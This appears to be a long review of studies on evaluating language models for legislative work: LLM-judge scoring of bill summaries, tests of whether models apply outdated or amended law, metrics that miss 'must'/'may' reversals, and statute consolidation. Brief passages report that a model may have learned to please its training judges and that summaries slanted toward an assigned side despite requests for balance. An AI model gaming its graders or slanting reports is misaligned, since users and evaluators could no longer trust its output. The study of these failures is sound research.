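| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Large | 89.1 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | Small | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Large | 88.3 |
| Snowdon-1.1-Small | Small | 88.1 |
| Snowdon-1.0-Large | Large | 87.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Large | 87.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Large | 86.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Large | 84.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small | 84.3 |
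| Qwen3.5 397B | Large | 82.5 |

The scores are high and close together, and larger models have no clear advantage. Qwen3.6 35B scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.8, although Opus led it by more than 10 points on the study's legal reasoning tests. Summarizing a bill may now be easy enough that a small model does it as well as a large one, or the judge may overlook errors that a stronger model would avoid. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

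The Thomson model's history suggests that style may affect the scores. Its developers started from Qwen3.5 397B, which scored 82.5. They adjusted that model's values to produce Snowdon-1.0-Large, then trained it further with an emphasis on legal and other professional work. Snowdon already had 5.4 of the 7.5 points that Thomson gained over Qwen. Training on values probably did not teach the model to read statutes, so it may have changed the length or style of the summaries in ways the judge preferred. But the smaller models don't show the same pattern, since Snowdon-1.1-Small scored slightly lower than the Qwen model it came from.

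If the five qualities count equally, a summary with full marks for accuracy, clarity, concision and freedom from fabrication, but half marks for completeness, scores 90. Such a summary could leave out the penalties and the effective date, so a score of 90 does not mean that 90% of the summaries were free of error.

The reference summaries also limit how reliable these ratings are. A judge that checks for missing content by comparing a model's summary with the reference will not penalize the model for omitting a provision that the reference also omits. It may also count a correct detail as a fabrication if the detail is in the bill but not in the reference.

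The comparison might have favored Anthropic's models, because the judge was also from Anthropic and earlier research found that models tend to overrate their own output. But two of the three Anthropic models finished near the bottom, so there is no obvious sign of this bias. The comparison might also have favored Thomson, because its developers used LLM judges to reward it during training. It may have learned to produce what such judges score highly, as well as to write better summaries.

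### How well judges agree with experts

Chen and colleagues also compared several scoring methods with the judgments of four legal experts, using answers to legal questions rather than bill summaries. In the table, a correlation of 1 means a method's scores rise and fall exactly in line with the experts', and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

| Scoring method | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|
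| Word overlap (ROUGE-L) | 0.11 |
| Word overlap (BLEU) | 0.12 |
| LLM judge, one overall mark | 0.35 |
| LLM judge, claim by claim (RAGChecker) | 0.38 |
| LLM judge, several qualities (G-Eval) | 0.42 |
| LLM judge, several qualities (GPTScore) | 0.48 |
| LLM judge, checklist from the reference answer (DeCE) | 0.78 |

Word-overlap scores were almost useless for predicting the experts' ratings. A judge that gave each summary a single overall mark predicted them better, but its marks still often differed from the experts'.

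DeCE, the method that did best, was developed by the same researchers who tested it. It starts with a reference answer that separates required information from merely helpful information. The judge turns the required part into a checklist and counts how many items the model's answer covers, which gives recall. Leaving out merely helpful information therefore doesn't lower recall. The judge also breaks the model's answer into claims and checks each one against the whole reference answer, which gives precision. Experts who reviewed the checklists found that about 12% of the items needed revision.

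As far as the description of the test shows, the judge scored every bill summary for the same five qualities, not against a checklist written for each bill. That is closer to the methods that correlated at 0.42 and 0.48. Chen and colleagues warn that a fixed set of qualities "cannot capture what a specific question actually requires". A checklist for the invented data broker clause would include the change from "must" to "may", the new threshold and the starting date. A summary that missed the change from "must" to "may" would fail one item out of three, but a judge asked for a general impression of completeness might score it almost as highly as a summary that included it.

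The wording of the judge's instructions also affects its ratings. *LP-Eval* (2026), a paper on legal propositions drawn from court cases, cites research that found systematic biases in LLM judges given no examples. It also cites other research in which evaluators agreed more when they answered a list of yes-or-no questions instead of giving a single rating.

In a separate part of the Thomson study, 35 attorney editors compared Thomson's answers with those of five rival systems. They rated Thomson 5 to 10 points higher for completeness, but the systems were within 2.4 points of each other on legal soundness. Thomson had access to legal research tools that its rivals lacked, which may explain part of its lead. Only about 20 of the 2,009 legal requests (1%) were for summaries, so the study provides little evidence about them.

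### Longer texts, higher marks

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) allows an LLM judge's scores to be compared with cheaper measures. The study gave six models descriptions of 15 changes to Romanian law and asked them to guess the reasons that the official explanatory memorandum gave for each change. The models did not see the memoranda, so the task tests prediction rather than summarizing, but the scoring works as it does for summaries, with an LLM judge comparing each output with an official text.

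Each model summarized each law five times, for a total of 450 summaries. The judge rated how closely each summary matched the memorandum overall, on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini averaged about 4.6, while three Llama models from Meta averaged between 3.8 and 4.0.

The judge's scores correlated at 0.42 with ROUGE-1 and at −0.04 with cosine similarity, which estimates how close texts are in meaning by using numerical representations of them. GPT-5-chat ranked first and GPT-5-mini last on cosine similarity, but the judge gave them the same average score. A researcher could therefore reach a different conclusion about the best model by changing the measure. No person rated the outputs, so it is unclear which measure was wrong.

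Output length predicted the judge's score better than either measure did, with a correlation of 0.56. The three higher-scoring models wrote between 5,500 and 8,600 characters on average, and the Llama models about 3,000. Longer texts may deserve higher scores because they have room for more of the official arguments, but a judge biased toward length would produce the same correlation. The difference matters for bill summaries because such a bias would reward padding. Asking every model for the same length would help separate the two explanations.

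The judge also never gave a score below 3, and it gave Llama 3.3 70B exactly 4 for coverage of the arguments in 97% of cases. Scores that vary so little can't distinguish a good output from a mediocre one.

High average scores concealed errors in some outputs. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for getting the facts right, because it invented article numbers, gave wrong dates and named institutions that did not fit. Even 4.09 seems high for a model that had to guess the facts in a document it had not seen, although the description of each law would have supplied some of them. The models did best on routine changes, such as those that put European Union directives into national law, and worst on proposals with a particular political motive, such as one that set aside money for a specific religious institution. For those proposals, they tended to give plausible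 reasons that had no basis in the official text.

### Checking one statement at a time

A judge can check each statement in a summary against the source instead of giving the summary an overall mark. The judge must be able to tell whether a statement is faithful to a text, and researchers at RAND, a US research organization, tested language models on this in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026). They gave the models claims about policy research reports and asked how truthful each claim was. The six possible answers allowed for cases such as partial inaccuracies, unsupported assertions and conclusions that a reader could infer.

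In preliminary tests, the systems chose the right category for between 48% and 54% of the claims, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six categories. The low accuracy is worrying for anyone who wants to use a model as a judge, but it probably overstates the danger. A judge that calls a claim "unsupported" when it is "partly inaccurate" has still detected a problem, and choosing only between true and false would be easier. The claims also concerned research reports, whose language differs from that of statutes. RAND's published April 2026 summary of the work doesn't name the systems, so it is hard to say whether newer ones would do better.

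To find omissions, the judge also has to work from the source to the summary. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype that works in both directions. It is for lawyers who use depositions, which are records of sworn pretrial testimony and often run to hundreds of pages. A model lists the key facts in the testimony, with the page and line for each. A judge then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or missing in the summary, and the lawyer decides which missing facts to add.

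The prototype also checks whether the cited passage supports each statement. One summary mentioned a $10 million life insurance policy. The testimony supported the amount but not the claim that the policy was for life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient.

The same method could work for a bill, using a list of its duties, exceptions, penalties and dates. But if the model that writes the list overlooks an exception, the method will not detect that the summary omits it. The design is promising, although its error rate is unknown because Farzi and colleagues demonstrate the prototype on nine depositions and do not measure how complete its lists are.

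### Summaries written for one side

Some omissions result from the user's request. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B summarize 200 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal cases and half private-law disputes. They asked the models to summarize each decision with no assigned role, as a judge, and as an advocate for each side, such as a prosecutor and a defense attorney.

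In a preliminary test, another model, o3-mini, compared the o1 summaries with neutral ones from a Swiss law blog. It looked for legal points that the blog included and o1 left out, and gave each summary a bias score from 0 to 10. Summaries written in the role of a judge averaged about 6.5. Scores were about half a point higher for summaries written as a defense attorney or as an attorney on either side of a private dispute, but only 0.15 higher for those written as a prosecutor.

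These differences were consistent but small. The high score for judges is also odd, because their prompt called for an impartial decision. The score probably measured all omissions, including harmless ones. Length does not explain why summaries for attorneys scored worse, because they were much longer than those for judges. The model o1 wrote about 700 words for an attorney in a private dispute and 400 for a judge.

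In the prompts for attorneys, the researchers asked for a summary of the arguments that supported the client and a rebuttal of the other side, which explains some of the slant. For prosecutors, who must by law in Switzerland consider evidence on both sides, they asked for both. In the main study, the researchers listed the facts and legal arguments in each decision, labelled them as favorable or unfavorable to one side, and had two other models check which ones each summary included. Summaries tended to favor the assigned role even when the researchers had asked for balance.

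The study did not include legislation, but people who read bills also have interests. A trade association might ask what a bill means for its members, and a campaign group might ask how the same bill benefits the public. If models behave as they did with the Swiss decisions, the association's summary might leave out a new right for consumers, and the campaign group's might leave out an exemption. Cho and colleagues also worry that models may start to infer a user's role from earlier conversations and slant a summary the user wanted to be neutral.

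## Tests of whether models notice a change in the law

A controlled test can show whether a model read the provision in front of it or relied on its memory of the statute, which a rating of its summary doesn't reveal. Researchers change only one thing in a legal text, such as a number or a "must". The model's output should change if the edit changes the law, but not if it changes only the wording. In a variant of this test, researchers supply an unedited but wrong version of the text, such as today's statute for a dispute from 2014.

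Most of these tests require models to produce a quotation or answer a legal question, so they provide indirect evidence about how well models summarize and tag legislation.

### Old text in place of new

Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *BLT*, ran an early test of this kind. They made a small edit to one subdivision in each of several sections of the US Code, then gave models the edited section and asked for the exact text of that subdivision. If the subdivision contained a number, they raised or lowered it by one. Otherwise they changed a cross-reference, or swapped "and" with "or" or "shall" with "may". The models had almost certainly seen the original text in training, so a model that answered from memory would give the unedited version.

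On 1,000 short prompts, Claude 2.1 returned the old text 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times, GPT-4-turbo 44 times and Google's chat-bison-32k 4 times. These errors are rare but hard to spot, because the output is a real provision that used to be the law. At Claude 2.1's rate, a collection of 5,000 amended provisions would contain about 85 outdated ones.

Models returned the wrong subdivision more often than the old text, and this error became more common as prompts got longer. GPT-4o gave the correct amended text in 94% of cases when prompts were limited to 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), but in 28% when the limit was 128,000. With the longest prompts, it returned the old text once in 100 attempts.

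Models also fall back on memory outside law. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that models often used only their stored knowledge when a question required them to combine it with conflicting information in the prompt.

The newest models tested in BLT are GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and there seems to be no published retest on later models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never returned the old text in its 100 shortest prompts, although its training data may have included the test. Fine-tuning on similar examples raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on amended sections from 56% to 100%, so the weakness was not hard to fix. The BLT figures are best read as results for models from 2024 and earlier, not as estimates for current ones.

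### Rules that are too old or too new

A model without the right text may apply a superseded rule because the amendment came after its training data ended, or it may apply the current rule to events that an older one governs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) presents a German benchmark that tests for each error separately. Gemini 3 Pro Preview drafted 697 questions from successive versions of six statutes, and two senior law students and a lawyer accepted 312 of them. They rejected some questions because both versions of the law led to the same answer.

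In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. The law required a signed letter until the end of 2024 but now allows an email, so the objection is valid. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017, although a judge is available to decide. The law has allowed police to do this only since August 2017, so the order is unlawful.

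The five models answered questions in four settings. In the first they answered from memory, and in the second they could search the web. In the other two, a program extracted the date from the question and limited the search to provisions in force on that date. In one of these, the program searched for text similar to the question, and in the other, the model chose sections from the statute's table of contents. The table shows the percentage of answers whose conclusion an LLM judge marked as fully correct.

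| Model | Law that governs | Memory | Web search | Dated law, by similarity | Dated law, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | New rule | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | New rule | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old rule, one provision | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old rule, one provision | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old rule, one provision | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
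| ChatGPT-5.2 | Old rule, several provisions | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Old rule, several provisions | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old rule, several provisions | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

ChatGPT-5.1's score of 40% from memory may be worse than guessing, since many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer. A model that confidently applies the old rule would be expected to score poorly, because the questions were chosen so that the old rule gives the wrong answer. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined to answer, and the judge found that none of its answers from memory had fully correct reasoning.

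The prompt explains some of the other low scores. It told models to rely only on the legal texts supplied and to decline if these were insufficient, but the memory setting supplied none. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about a single old provision, which was arguably the right response to that prompt.

Web search was less reliable than the dated collections. When models used web search, they scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale of 0 to 1, on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones. The other settings showed no significant difference between the two periods, so the searches probably tended to find recent versions of the law.

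The table cannot show which type of error is more common, because different models were tested on each type of question. The judge's marks for conclusions are fairly trustworthy. In a check of 192 answers, they agreed closely with a legal expert's (kappa 0.86), though agreement was lower on whether an answer cited the right provisions (0.55).

### Knowing the old law and not using it

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, found that when models apply the current rule to an old case, the main cause is probably not ignorance of the older rule. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese civil cases from the years after the Civil Code replaced several statutes in 2021. The models read the facts of each case and had to name the provisions that governed it, in the right version.

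The score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court cited, divided by the number that either cited. With their reasoning settings turned up, all nine models scored above 0.70 when the Civil Code governed and below 0.25 when an older statute did. But when shown a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an older statute, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time.

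Most models did better when given a general reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law was retroactive. The reminder raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from under 0.15 to about 0.50, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from under 0.03 to about 0.11. It is easy to add to a prompt, but it does not replace supplying the right text.

When the answer is a figure in the text, models almost always answer correctly if they are given the right version of the law. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, asked eleven models for rates and thresholds in French tax law on particular dates. The models got 2.7% right when they had only the current text, and 98.3% when a search system selected from all the dated versions.

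The 2.7% is weak evidence of how often such errors occur in practice, because the researchers kept only questions that no model had answered correctly from memory, and for 208 of the 209 questions the current text did not contain the answer. The 98.3% is more informative. It is well above the German results, probably because the German questions required models to apply a rule to facts, not just find a number. The German search systems may also have missed the right provision in some cases.

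### Changed rules and changed wording

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is the cleanest test of how models answer when given the wrong version of a law. It turned 1,670 Thai court decisions into legal questions. It then gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the sections of law the court had relied on, once as they stood on the day of the decision and once as they stood in September 2026. Three LLM judges graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the Thai bar examination's scale.

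When the sections had not changed since the decision, the average score barely differed between the two runs (0.01 points), as it should. When at least one had been amended but none repealed, the current text lowered the score by 0.25 points. When a section had been repealed, leaving no current text to supply for it, the score fell by 0.79 points.

The researchers then divided the 759 amended cases by what the amendment had changed. In 428 cases it had changed the rule the question depended on, and using the current text lowered the score by 0.45 points. In the other 331 it had changed only the wording, and using the current text did not lower the score.

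One change reworded a section that divided property equally between "the man and the woman" on divorce, so that it now gives each spouse an equal share. The question was whether two plots of land should be split in half, and the answer is the same under both versions. In a bankruptcy case, an amendment replaced a reference to "the two preceding sections" with a reference to section 115 alone. Buyers who had acted in good faith lost their protection under section 114 as a result, and this reversed the answer.

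The size of an edit was a poor guide to its importance. Smaller-than-average rule changes lowered scores by 0.21 points and larger ones by 0.54, while wording changes of any size barely lowered them. A program that ranks amendments by how many characters they change would put the bankruptcy amendment below many harmless redrafts.

The result for wording changes follows partly from how the group was defined, because it contains only cases in which both texts should lead to the same answer. The result still shows that rewording did not confuse the models. The paper's main text says that the researchers sorted the cases manually, but a table caption says that the LLM judge did.

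Models scored lower when the supplied text was outdated or too recent, which suggests that they were using it. A model answering only from memory would have scored the same in both runs. Muse Glimmer 30B, the best of the 13, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, more than most of the weaker models.

The effect is small compared with the models' other problems. Even with the right text, none of the 13 models averaged more than 5.8 out of 10. On the amended cases, their verdicts matched the court's 59.2% of the time with the right text and 57.6% with the current text, so most of the loss was in the quality of their reasoning. Their score for citing the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1, even where the rule had changed, so checking section numbers would miss most of the decline.

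Akarajaradwong and colleagues also tested stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, but only with the law in force at the time of the decision. The better open-weight models tended to lose more points when given the wrong text, so these models might lose even more. But the prompt states the date of the decision, so a strong model might notice that the text is too recent. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory alone, so it could sometimes correct for the wrong text.

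### Four lines out of 351

People who track legislation often need to know when a change occurred, which requires comparing versions. Stuhlmann and colleagues tested four fairly small models, such as GPT-5.4-mini, on this task with 547 questions about 355 dated texts from five UK acts. The models answered 21% to 26% of the questions correctly with an ordinary search and 68% to 75% with VersionRAG, the researchers' own system.

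Most of the improvement came from organizing the texts by version and searching only the right one, which alone brought accuracy to 65–70%. VersionRAG also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores a description of each change. This added 2 to 9 points, although the gain for the smallest model could be due to chance.

An amendment can change only a few lines of a long legal text. Part 1 of Schedule 4 to the UK's Localism Act 2011 is more than 100 kilobytes long, but only 4 of its 351 non-empty lines differ between the versions of November 2012 and May 2022, because a Welsh statute removed a single subparagraph. A model that read both versions in full would have to find that deletion in otherwise identical text.

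Most pairs in the collection differ much more. In the median pair, 21% of the lines changed, partly because the researchers kept at most four versions of each part, often years apart. In 12 of the 259 pairs, the enacted text was identical and only the website's editorial notes differed. A tracker that reported every difference between files would raise a false alarm for each of those 12.

The editorial notes also made the test easier. In 9 of 10 sampled questions about supposedly unstated changes, a note in one of the texts mentioned the change, for example with the words "inserted (1.10.2012)". Models may do worse in places where official texts lack such notes. A language model wrote the questions and answers, and no legal practitioner reviewed them. However, the researchers found no wrong answers in a sample of 60.

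### What carries over to summaries and trackers

The Thai and French results both suggest that models largely follow the version of a law they receive, even when it is the wrong one. Giving a model the relevant date and the text in force on that date should therefore prevent more errors than asking it to be careful.

It is less clear how often a model would include an old rule in a summary of a new text. Models may rely more on memory when paraphrasing than when copying, as they did in BLT, but current models may also be much better at following a supplied text. The tests don't measure either effect.

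Missing a change in the law should affect subject tags less than summaries, because the tags often stay the same when a rule is reversed. A database field that records duties, thresholds or penalties would have to change with the law. Even entries that were correct when made can become outdated. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that 2.3% of the citations in part of their earlier benchmark, based on 2024 law, no longer matched the text of the law two years later. A tracker should keep repealed provisions with their dates, because questions about past events may depend on them.

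Researchers could test summaries directly by giving a model two copies of a bill that differ only in whether one provision says "must" or "may," and checking whether the summaries reflect that difference. A third copy, reworded without changing its meaning, would serve as the control. Most common automatic scores don't register a change from "must" to "may," so running this test on thousands of bills would require one that does.

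### Automatic scores and reversed duties

*LEXFLIP* (Baral, 2026) tests 13 scores that researchers use to check whether a rewritten text keeps its meaning. It uses 373 French sentences from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act and Highway Safety Code, each with one small edit. The edits include changing "must" to "may", "before" to "after" and "all" to "some", removing a "not", and multiplying an amount by ten. On average, about 93% of the words stay the same.

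Each score was applied to three pairs: the original sentence with itself, with the edited sentence, and with an unrelated provision. The margin is how far the score drops after the edit, as a share of its drop for the unrelated provision:

margin = (identical − edited) / (identical − unrelated)

A margin of 1 means that the edited sentence scores as low as an unrelated one, and a margin near 0 means that it scores almost as high as an identical one. One version of BERTScore, which compares two texts using numerical representations of their words' meanings, averaged 1.000 for identical pairs, 0.982 for edited ones and 0.193 for unrelated ones. Its margin is (1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193), or about 0.02.

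| Type of score | Margin |
|---|---|
| Entailment, both directions (does each text follow from the other?) | 0.67 |
| Entailment, one direction | 0.42 to 0.47 |
| LLM judge (DeepSeek) | 0.37 |
| Word overlap | 0.08 |
| Similarity of whole sentences, four models | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| BERTScore, three versions | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Difference in length | 0.01 |

The scores meant to capture meaning changed even less than simple word overlap did. Only the entailment scores and the LLM judge's ratings changed substantially, and the judge still gave the edited sentences an average of 6.7 out of 10. Its ratings were much lower when a duty became a power (4.7) than when a power became a duty (8.0), although both edits change the law.

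The judge was lenient partly because its instructions were to deduct one point for each error, so reversing the whole clause could count as a single error. In a comparison of prompts, a plain instruction without a list of error types raised the judge's margin from 0.42 to 0.69. A judge that rates bill summaries for general accuracy might be similarly lenient toward a reversed duty, but the test used only one judge model and no bill summaries.

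Some edits were harder to detect than others. Averaged over all 13 scores, the margin was 0.33 for removing "not", 0.27 for swapping "before" and "after", 0.26 for increasing an amount tenfold and 0.24 for changing "must" to "may". It was only 0.07 for swapping "and" with "or" and 0.04 for swapping the insurer with the insured, which changes who is bound.

The high margin for entailment may somewhat overstate how well it detects changes in the law, because the models behind these scores learn from examples full of negations and opposites, much like the edits in the test. The test also had no control with harmless rewording, so it is unclear how often the models would reject a correct paraphrase. No lawyers rated the edits, but few would dispute that changing "must" to "may" alters a law.

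A score can also do well on these edits but be poor at judging real rewrites. Baral compared the scores with five law students' ratings of insurance clauses that GPT-4 Turbo had simplified. The correlation with the ratings was 0.40 for the two-way entailment score, 0.64 for the difference in length alone and 0.76 for the LLM judge. Length did well because omissions were the most common error, and a simplified clause that leaves something out is usually shorter. The difference in length would barely change if a summary replaced "may" with "must".

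## Attempts to rebuild amended statutes word for word

Consolidation is a strict test because it leaves little to a rater's judgment. After a legislature amends a statute, a government office usually publishes the new full text, and a program can compare a model's version with it character by character. An exact match can differ from the official text only in spacing, so a version that replaces "must" with "may" fails, even though that change barely affects most automatic scores.

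A model can also get a consolidated statute wrong by correcting its grammar, because amending instructions have to be applied to the letter, even if the result is ungrammatical. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (Silber, 2023) gives the example of an article on who may stand for election as a commercial court judge. Because of a mistake in an earlier amendment, the article contained the words "Who were not were subject to" until a law of October 2022 removed the extra verb.

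In France, only the original act and its amendments are authentic. The official consolidated version on the government's website has no legal force, but most lawyers rely on it, as do the drafters of new bills, so an error in it can carry over into the next amendment.

Outdated legal text also causes problems, and *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) uses a German case to explain why faster consolidation would be useful. In October 2019 a court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium, relying on noise limits that a new regulation had replaced two years earlier. The new limits were five decibels higher.

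### One instruction, then two

The paper's simplest example amends a provision of the German Civil Code. Under that provision, shortened here, volunteer board members who receive no more than €3,000 a year are liable only for intent or gross negligence. The amendment replaces "3,000" with "5,000". The model has to find the right place, change the number and copy everything else exactly.

An amendment may depend on an earlier one. In an example adapted from the Criminal Code, prosecutors pursue property damage only if the victim files a complaint. The first amendment adds a sentence that lets them act without a complaint when the damage exceeds 10,000 euros. The second inserts "or affecting public infrastructure" after "10,000 euros" in that new sentence. If the model gets the first amendment wrong, the second has no text to change.

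Effective dates complicate such chains of amendments. The French law of October 2022 replaced the last paragraph of the article on commercial court judges with a passage that mentioned the "trade directory". Its next part replaced those two words with the name of a new national register, but only from 1 January 2023. One short law therefore produced two versions of the article, the first of which was in force for just over two months.

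The order of operations matters even within one sentence. Material from a workshop held by Japan's Digital Agency (2024) shows an instruction that changes "Article 35" to "Article 36" and "Article 36" to "Article 37" in a table of contents. Both replacements refer to the original text, so a program that made them one after the other would wrongly turn the old Article 35 into Article 37. Japanese officials still created and checked consolidated texts by hand in 2024.

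### GPT-4.1-mini and four German codes

Prior and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 908 amendments, each paired with the section it changed. The pairs came from 140 issues of Germany's Federal Law Gazette and covered changes to four major codes between 2019 and 2025. Given the old section and the amendment, the model had to return the complete new section. The researchers compared only the amended sections, since including the rest of each code would have inflated the results.

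The model produced an exact match for 50.3% of the pairs. It also processed 117 chains, averaging 2.79 amendments each, applying each amendment to its own previous output. Only 20.5% of the chains ended in an exact match. The table gives two similarity scores for the single amendments, ROUGE-1 for shared words and BERTScore for similar meaning.

| Code | Single amendments | Exact match | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Chains with an exact final text |
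|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code | 162 | 75.9% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 8 of 28 |
| Civil Code | 177 | 59.3% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 5 of 9 |
| Commercial Code | 254 | 52.8% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 10 of 37 |
| Income Tax Act | 315 | 30.2% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 of 43 |
| All | 908 | 50.3% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 24 of 117 |

The similarity scores are nearly useless here, because the Income Tax Act has the highest similarity but the fewest exact matches. If exact matches score 1, the inexact outputs for that act must have averaged about 0.97 on ROUGE-1, compared with about 0.77 for the Civil Code. The model evidently made frequent small errors in tax law and rarer, larger ones in civil law. Averaging the similarity scores makes the tax results look better, even though a small error in a tax provision can mean a wrong rate.

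A program can also score high by returning the old text unchanged. In the paper's English version, the sentence about volunteer board members has 20 words, and the amendment changes one, so the old sentence would score 0.95 on ROUGE-1, almost the same as the model's average of 0.96. Prior and colleagues don't report scores for the unamended sections, which readers need for comparison.

### How errors build up

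If errors at each step are independent and nothing later repairs them, the chance that a chain ends in an exact match is

chance = pⁿ

where p is the exact-match rate for a single amendment and n is the number of amendments. For the Criminal Code, p is 0.76 and the average chain has 2.5 amendments, so about half of the chains should be exact. The same calculation for all four codes predicts about 25 exact chains in total, and the model produced 24.

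The close fit is partly luck, because the formula predicts 14 exact chains for the Criminal Code and the model produced 8, while it did better than predicted on the Civil and Commercial Codes. Still, the accumulation of ordinary errors is enough to explain the drop from 50% to 21%, without a further cause such as long histories making the model more error-prone. Even a system that applied each amendment correctly 99% of the time would have an 18% chance of at least one error in a section after 20 amendments.

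BERTScore hardly changed, falling from 0.978 for single amendments to 0.973 for chains. Judged by that score alone, the model would appear able to rebuild statutes amended over decades.

### What the errors would have done

A legal expert reviewed 100 randomly selected outputs that did not match the official text. For each one, the expert judged how serious the error would be if the output were the law.

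| Effect of the error | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Cosmetic, such as punctuation | 13 |
| Meaning effectively unchanged | 14 |
| Limited or technical, such as a minor cross-reference | 24 |
| Material, such as a changed threshold, exception or addressee | 36 |
| Major, such as "may" for "must", "and" for "or", or a changed penalty | 12 |
| Could make the provision invalid | 0 |

(The published figures add up to 99.) Material and major errors, which are the consequential ones, make up 48% of the sample. If the sample is typical of the single amendments, about a quarter of all 908 outputs contained a consequential error. That is better than the exact-match rate suggests, but the error rate is still far too high for a text that people would rely on as the law. Prior and colleagues call the occurrence of major errors "minimal", which seems generous for 12 outputs in 100.

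The expert also estimated how much work each correction would take. In 78 cases, an editor would need to fix at most a few neighboring sentences, and in the other 22, a whole section. None required changes to other laws. These estimates don't include the work of finding the errors. An editor could correct a wrong threshold in seconds, but without an official text to compare with, they would have to check every instruction again to find it.

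Only one expert did the ratings, so it is unclear how closely another lawyer would have agreed on which errors were technical and which were material.

### Errors that were not the model's

Some of the mismatches had other causes. The Federal Law Gazette publishes amendments as multi-column PDFs, and text extraction software can scramble or lose parts of them. Prior and colleagues used a larger model, GPT-4.1, to pull the amendments and their dates out of the extracted text. They told it in the prompt that there is always an effective date. When they were looking for changes to a particular law, they also required it to assign at least one article to that law, even if it was uncertain. Under these instructions, GPT-4.1 had to guess when the text was unclear. If it guessed wrong, GPT-4.1-mini would have produced a mismatch even by applying the amendment exactly as given.

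The reference texts were also imperfect. Germany has no official archive of past versions of its statutes, so the researchers built one from daily copies of a government website that shows only the current text. The website can be more than a year out of date. A change to a telecommunications privacy act that took effect in May 2024 was still missing at the end of July 2025. A correct output could therefore differ from the reference text. The researchers left out five gazette issues with retroactive amendments for this reason, and another three because they were too long for the model.

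Prior and colleagues blame these faults particularly for the poor results on the Income Tax Act. Without that act, the exact-match rate for single amendments would be 61%. They also suggest that tax law is harder because it is more complex, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The expert rated the seriousness of each error but not its cause, so nobody knows how many of the 451 mismatches the model caused.

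No published study appears to have repeated the test with a model from 2026. A stronger model would probably make fewer mistakes of its own, but it could not recover words lost in the PDF extraction, and even its correct output would not match a reference text that contained errors. A retest would need amendment text with no missing words and a checked reference text for its score to be a useful measure of the model's ability.

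### A French finance bill

The main earlier test of language models used a live bill. In *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation*, Etcheverry, Real and Chavallard (2024) fine-tuned versions of OpenLLaMA, a freely available model, on French articles and their amendments. In their first tests, on 302 amendments, the largest version got at least half of the articles completely right. The smallest version, with 3 billion parameters, tended to return the old article unchanged. The 7-billion version did better on the typical article but sometimes invented text, so it averaged more wrong words (13.5 against 10.0).

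Between September and December 2023, the researchers ran their system on the 2024 finance bill, for which French officials also used AI summaries. By mid-December the bill made 1,399 simple changes to 606 articles of law. One program split the bill into instructions, and another correctly identified the article each instruction amended 82% of the time. People checked the work at two points.

The paper's abstract reports a success rate of more than 63%. That figure covers only the roughly half of cases that the model could process. The others were too long or contained tables.

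| Model | Cases it could process | Correct among those | Correct among all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 13B, fine-tuned | 49.8% | 63.2% | 31% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 91.3% | 61.4% | 56% |

The last column is the product of the other two, and it reverses the ranking. GPT-4 was also more accurate than OpenLLaMA on the cases that OpenLLaMA could process, getting 73.6% of them right. GPT-4 did about equally well on short and long texts, while OpenLLaMA's accuracy fell on texts longer than about 1,000 tokens.

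Two features of the scoring may have raised these figures. The comparison ignored commas and accents, so it was looser than the German one. The researchers also made the reference texts by correcting GPT-4's output, so any error they overlooked would have counted as correct for GPT-4 and possibly as a failure for OpenLLaMA.

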